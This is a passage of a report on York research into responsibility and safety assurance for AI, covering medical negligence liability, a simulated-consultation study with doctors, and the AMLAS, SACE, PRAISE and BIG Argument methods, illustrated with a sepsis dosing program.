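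Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, gives a stronger reason to think the risk is limited. In English law, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did and that opinion has a logical basis. Berz argues that relying on an AI system endorsed by an official body, such as the one that issues national clinical guidelines, is at first sight reasonable practice. A doctor who followed such a system would then have a good defence, even if its advice was wrong.

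That defence has limits that matter for the insulin example. Berz says it could be negligent to rely on a system that nobody had validated for the relevant group of patients. A doctor who didn't know about the gap might therefore still be found negligent. Berz also wants to move part of the burden of justification from clinicians to the people who design, approve and endorse AI, which is close to what the York and Bradford team wanted.

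Evidence from the United States also counts against a liability sink. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 adults judged physicians less liable when the physicians had accepted the AI's advice. But the participants were answering as potential jurors, and in England judges normally decide negligence cases.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, has received its first claims with AI as a possible factor, according to an opinion article by Sokol cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Until courts decide such claims, the liability sink remains a well-argued prediction about English medical law.

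### Testing the idea with doctors

Shared CAIRE also tested how doctors behave with different kinds of AI. According to the University of York's *Doctor Says No* (2024), the team ran 63 simulated consultations between doctors and actors playing patients. The doctors had to advise on starting insulin or on a caesarean section. The AI was a convincing imitation, and the doctors learned this only afterwards.

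The team compared six ways of using AI. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) explain in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* that each doctor had three consultations, using three of the six versions chosen at random. Some versions only presented information, some made recommendations, and some dealt directly with the patient before the consultation. Other clinicians then read the transcripts and judged whether the doctors' decisions were appropriate, which resembles the legal test of responsible medical opinion.

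Doctors preferred an AI that highlighted relevant information, such as risk scores, without recommending a treatment, according to the University of York's *Perceived 'burden' of AI greatest threat to uptake in healthcare, study shows* (2025). Clinicians and actors both expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened, though a court might decide differently. The resulting white paper recommends that AI tools provide only information, at least until Parliament or the government reforms product liability. It also recommends that clinicians not have to defer to an AI as they might to a senior colleague.

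The University of York describes Shared CAIRE as funded by the MPS Foundation and "supported by" AR-TAS. That support may have been largely staff time. Habli, Porter and Lawton were the principal investigators, and Morgan led the legal work. The three York researchers, Habli, Porter and Morgan, were also AR-TAS investigators. Shared CAIRE is the closest documented match to the case studies that York promised, because AR-TAS staff worked with a partner hospital on a question of responsibility. But the study compared designs for AI tools and did not test AR-TAS's responsibility models.

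The argument has since become part of a campaign to change the law. In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society (MPS) cited the white paper in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) and asked the government to make AI developers strictly liable for defective systems, as they would be under a new European Union directive that expressly covers software. MPS's two examples of doctors facing claims, one over a dose of a blood-thinning drug and the other over a missed lung cancer, are hypothetical. MPS has an interest in the outcome, since reform could reduce the cost of claims against the doctors it protects. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was already reviewing product liability, and MPS expected it to consult on proposals in the second half of 2026.

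### NHS Digital, driving and standards

The AAIP's work with NHS Digital included joint conferences on the safety of digital health care. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's news archive lists one at York in 2019, with about 100 people, and another in 2022 that also covered ethics and governance. NHS Digital had therefore worked with the AAIP before it appeared on both AR-TAS lists. The conferences were AAIP events, not hospital trials of a method.

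In 2020 the AAIP published a framework for assuring the safety of highly automated vehicles, and in 2022 it published a report with two models for identifying the risks they introduce. Its clearest contribution to government policy came in August 2022, when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, published *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles*, with recommendations that McDermid had helped to shape. McDermid was also an AR-TAS investigator by then, but the AAIP reported the contribution as the work of its director.

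HORIBA MIRA's and Wayve's parts in AR-TAS are less clear. The team's published driving case, the Tempe collision, relied mostly on a public accident report. The TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the programme for a March 2024 event, lists Habli on a transport panel with a member of the Law Commission, in the same session as a talk by Wayve's director of public policy. Porter spoke at the event about responsibility for AI in health care. The AR-TAS team was evidently in contact with people who could use its work, but sharing a conference session with Wayve is weak evidence that the two worked on a case study together.

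The AAIP achieved more in technical guidance. In February 2021 it published AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, and it later added a software tool to help developers build the safety case. One of its demonstrators led to a report on the legal barriers to operating remote-controlled and autonomous ships in UK waters. Habli sat on safety committees at BSI, the UK's national standards body, and at MISRA, which publishes guidelines for safety-critical software. In October 2022 the AAIP publicised a BSI consultation on BS 30440, a standard for validating AI in health care, but this does not show that it helped write the standard.

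## The move to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy replaced the AAIP, with most of the same leaders. The Centre dates its launch to January 2024, just after the AAIP closed, but York did not announce it until 3 April, while AR-TAS was still running.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* values the AAIP's demonstrators at over £5.5m. The new centre still offers fellowships and funds some outside research, but it presents itself mainly as a research centre. Its priority domains are maritime, health and social care, and automotive. Its research covers the safety of AI systems throughout their working lives, human-centred design and "informed governance". The centre doesn't list responsibility as a research area, though it could come under governance.

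According to a University of York job advertisement, the centre is part of the Department of Computer Science, but it has its offices in the Institute for Safe Autonomy's building and contributes to the institute's "assurance pillar". The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) reported that Sarah Thompson, the institute's acting director, called the centre itself "the assurance pillar of ISA" in March 2025.

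### £10m or £13.9m

York calls the centre a £10m partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation. The foundation uses that figure too, but it also lists a £13.9m grant running from 2017 to 2028.

Those dates also cover the AAIP, so the £13.9m is probably the foundation's total for both bodies. If the AAIP received all of the £10m the foundation pledged in 2017, the centre's share is about £3.9m.

On that reading, the £10m can't be a second grant from the foundation, because two grants of £10m would exceed the total. York may have reused the original pledge to describe the partnership, or the figure may include contributions from York and others. Neither body has published a breakdown. Adding the £10m to the £13.9m would almost certainly count some money twice.

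### Where the AR-TAS researchers went

Three of the eight AR-TAS researchers had posts at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy in August 2026, according to its *Our team* page. The University of York listed two others on the leadership team of SAINTS, its UKRI-funded doctoral training centre in AI safety, which Habli directs.

| AR-TAS researcher | Post at the centre, August 2026 | On the SAINTS leadership team? |
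|---|---|---|
| John McDermid | Director | Yes |
| Ibrahim Habli | Research director | Yes, as director |
| Philippa Ryan | Lloyd's Register Foundation senior research fellow | No |
| Zoe Porter | None listed | Yes |
| Phillip Morgan | None listed | Yes |
| Joanna Al-Qaddoumi | None listed | No |
| Paul Noordhof | None listed | No |
| Annette Zimmermann | None listed | No |

All three researchers with posts at the centre are computer scientists or software engineers. Porter was still affiliated with it in 2025 but was not on the staff list by August 2026.

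The other two members of the centre's leadership team are Simon Burton, chair of systems safety and business lead, and Ana MacIntosh, director of strategic programmes. Burton was the first author of *Mind the Gaps*, so three of that article's six authors now help run the centre. MacIntosh managed the AAIP and represented the university during the design of the institute's building.

Nobody at the centre has "responsibility" in their job title. The closest successor to the AR-TAS philosophers is Laura Fearnley, a research associate in safe and ethical AI whose previous job, in Prague, was on roles and responsibility. When she joined in September 2024, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *CfAA expands its research team* (2024) described her work as causal modelling and the question of what counts as harm. The staff page adds "tracing accountability". She also co-wrote the 2025 responsibility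 paper with Ryan and Porter. The centre has therefore kept some expertise in responsibility, but as part of one research associate's job rather than in a team of philosophers and lawyers.

### The methods the centre inherited

The centre took over three methods from the AAIP. AMLAS is for the machine-learning part of a system, SACE is for the whole system in its surroundings, and PRAISE is for the ethics of using it. A sepsis program like AI Clinician, which *Mind the Gaps* discusses, shows how they differ.

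AMLAS has six stages. Developers establish what the machine-learning component must do for the system to be safe, turn this into specific safety requirements, and then justify the data, training, testing and deployment. Each stage produces part of an argument that the component meets its requirements.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe how York researchers used AMLAS on a sepsis program. One danger was a sudden change in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Lowering the dose quickly can make the patient's blood pressure collapse, and raising it quickly can disturb the heart's rhythm. The researchers counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute as large. The program recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 patient cases, while clinicians had made large changes in 3%.

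The researchers then changed what the program learned from. They gave it information about the relative change in dose and added a penalty to its training:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to the limit and grows in proportion to the excess above it. The researchers choose λ, which sets how heavily the penalty counts against the program's other goals. After retraining, the program recommended large changes in 8% of the same cases.

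This links a clinical danger to a specific line of mathematics, as AMLAS is meant to do. But 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and although the comparison shows that the program behaves more like clinicians, it doesn't show that patients would do better.

SACE, which the AAIP published in August 2022, covers the whole system around such a program. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes an eight-stage process that leads to a safety case for that system, with the AMLAS safety case inside it. Developers must argue that the system stays safe both within its intended conditions and when it leaves them.

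For the sepsis program, they would need to understand how an intensive care unit works in practice. According to an earlier study of drug infusions that Habli and colleagues mention, nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell them to go ahead, then write the prescription later. Software that required an electronic prescription first could delay urgent treatment, even if every dose it recommended was right.

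In PRAISE, the 2022 ethics argument by Porter and colleagues, using a system is ethically acceptable if no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The people making the case list the benefits, remaining risks and limits on human autonomy for each group, then argue that their distribution is fair. A hospital using the sepsis program might have to explain why patients poorly represented in the training data should bear more risk for less benefit.

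Critics of ethical principles for AI, such as Munn, say the principles are vague, remote from engineering and impossible to enforce. Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE defines its terms and has a place for arguing about trade-offs. Their answer on enforcement is less convincing because it depends on regulators adopting such frameworks. They illustrate PRAISE with an imaginary robo-taxi service, so the paper does not show how well PRAISE works in practice.

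PRAISE comes close to describing the liability sink. Porter and colleagues recognise that a system may respond to different reasons from the person overseeing it, who may still face the moral or legal consequences. They treat this as a limit on the person's autonomy.

But they deliberately leave out a principle of responsibility. In a footnote, they explain that responsibility is a complex subject with its own methods, particularly in law, and envisage "a separate responsibility assurance argument" that would eventually connect to PRAISE. That argument closely matches the responsibility assurance case that AR-TAS had promised.

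### Responsibility in the BIG Argument

In March 2025, the centre combined the three methods into the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) Argument, a template for the safety case of any AI system. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means connecting technical claims to social and ethical ones, and "grounded" means building on established safety practice. Three of the paper's seven authors, Habli, McDermid and Ryan, had worked on AR-TAS. The paper lists funding from the centre and SAINTS, but not from the AR-TAS grant.

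The template has four modules, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram for assurance cases that York developed in the 1990s:

- The ethics argument, based on PRAISE, is at the top.
- The system safety argument, based on SACE, supports it.
- An argument for a model with a specific purpose, based on AMLAS, can support the system argument.
- An argument for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do so instead or as well.

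For the sepsis program, the evidence about sudden dose changes would go into the purpose-specific module. It would support a claim in the system module that the hospital has controlled the danger of a harmful dose. That claim would in turn support one in the ethics module that patients don't bear unjustified risks. If developers built the program on a large language model, they would also need the general-purpose module, where they would argue, for each dangerous capability, either that the model lacks it or that safeguards reduce the risk enough. Habli and colleagues adapted this module from existing proposals for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, and acknowledge that such arguments are at an early stage.

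There is no module for responsibility. Habli and colleagues address it most directly in a closing remark called "Traceability for Accountability". They say that a chain of reasoning from the risk of harm to a model's design, data and testing gives a basis for accountability. They cite earlier work by Porter, among others, but do not discuss York's responsibility models there. Elsewhere, they mention the liability-sink article only as an example of research with a narrow focus.

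This tracing differs from the kind AR-TAS proposed. In the sepsis example, an investigator could follow the chain from a patient's collapse to the rule about sudden dose changes, and then to the penalty in the training. The chain does not have to include who chose the limit of 0.75, who accepted the remaining 8%, or who was supposed to notice if the program behaved differently on the ward. A responsibility model would record those people and their tasks. It could serve as evidence in the system module, especially for claims about human oversight, but the BIG Argument does not require one.

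Habli and colleagues do not explain why they left the models out. They may have wanted to combine methods that already had worked-out argument templates. PRAISE, SACE and AMLAS all had them, while the responsibility work had produced diagrams.

They acknowledge that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Organisations tend to adopt them because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also turn into paperwork, a danger highlighted by the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006. A responsibility assurance case would probably have the same problem, since a list of duties can look complete even when nobody has the time or authority to perform them.

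### Ships, hospitals and cars

The centre's largest announced industrial partnership is in shipping. DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* describes a four-year, £750,000 agreement called "A Star to Steer By". DNV is a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks that they comply. Habli, Ryan and Colin Paterson are developing reusable safety arguments for AI navigation, and DNV is helping to check that operators and regulators could use them. The agreement also pays for two PhD students in SAINTS.

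Two of the three York researchers came from AR-TAS, but the announced plan includes no work on responsibility. Judging by the plan, this is a missed opportunity, since the AR-TAS team had already applied its definitions to a crewless ship.

The centre has kept its link with Ufonia, an AR-TAS partner, through its health work. Ernest Lim, who leads Ufonia's science team, is also a research student at the centre and chief investigator on several of their joint grants. The centre has worked with Ufonia and Moorfields Eye Hospital on the safety of AI systems that talk to patients. The project descriptions concern safety rather than responsibility, and the collaboration with Bradford remains the clearest example of research on responsibility in health care.

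In January 2025 the centre also backed CERSI-AI, a new centre of excellence to help regulators deal with AI and digital health technologies. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2025 news* (2025), CERSI-AI aims to balance innovation with "safe and responsible deployment". "Responsible" here seems to mean careful or ethical, and the announcement does not mention AR-TAS's research on who is responsible. Health regulators would be an obvious audience for that research, but there is no sign that CERSI-AI has used it.

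In April 2025 the centre won £460,000 from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, for its SAFER-ADS project. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), Burton's team is using simulations to find out how frontier AI models could be safe enough for fully automated driving, and will also write a safety case compatible with existing automotive standards. The grant comes from ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme, which was already funding a project by York's Radu Calinescu on the mathematics of uncertainty.

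None of the six named members of the SAFER-ADS team was on the AR-TAS staff, and the announcement includes no research on responsibility. It cites the Tempe collision as an example of how hard it is to predict road conditions, not for the organisational failures that appear in York's responsibility models. A project about the capabilities of AI models can reasonably focus on the technical problem, but its safety case will still need to cover what people should do when the models fail.

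### SAINTS and the work of 2026

SAINTS is the most likely place for responsibility research to continue. It has £16.2m, took its first students in the 2024/25 academic year and plans to train 60. The Lloyd's Register Foundation says SAINTS teaching builds on AI, safety science, philosophy, law and the social sciences, a mix close to that of AR-TAS. The SAINTS leadership team includes Habli, McDermid, Morgan and Porter, along with Tom Stoneham, a philosopher from AR-TAS's panel of experts. However, its stated subject is lifelong safety, and its published descriptions do not set out a separate programme on responsibility.

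The centre does not appear to have published a paper mainly about responsibility in 2026, and the former AR-TAS team's most recent papers on the subject are from 2025. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the 2026 paper closest in authorship to AR-TAS, is about safety cases for frontier AI. It is by Shaun Feakins with Habli and Morgan, both former AR-TAS investigators. The centre's news in 2026 has included articles on ships' pilots and on why language models should explain their actions. When the University of York advertised research posts in safe AI that year, it named developing and reviewing safety cases as a key focus.
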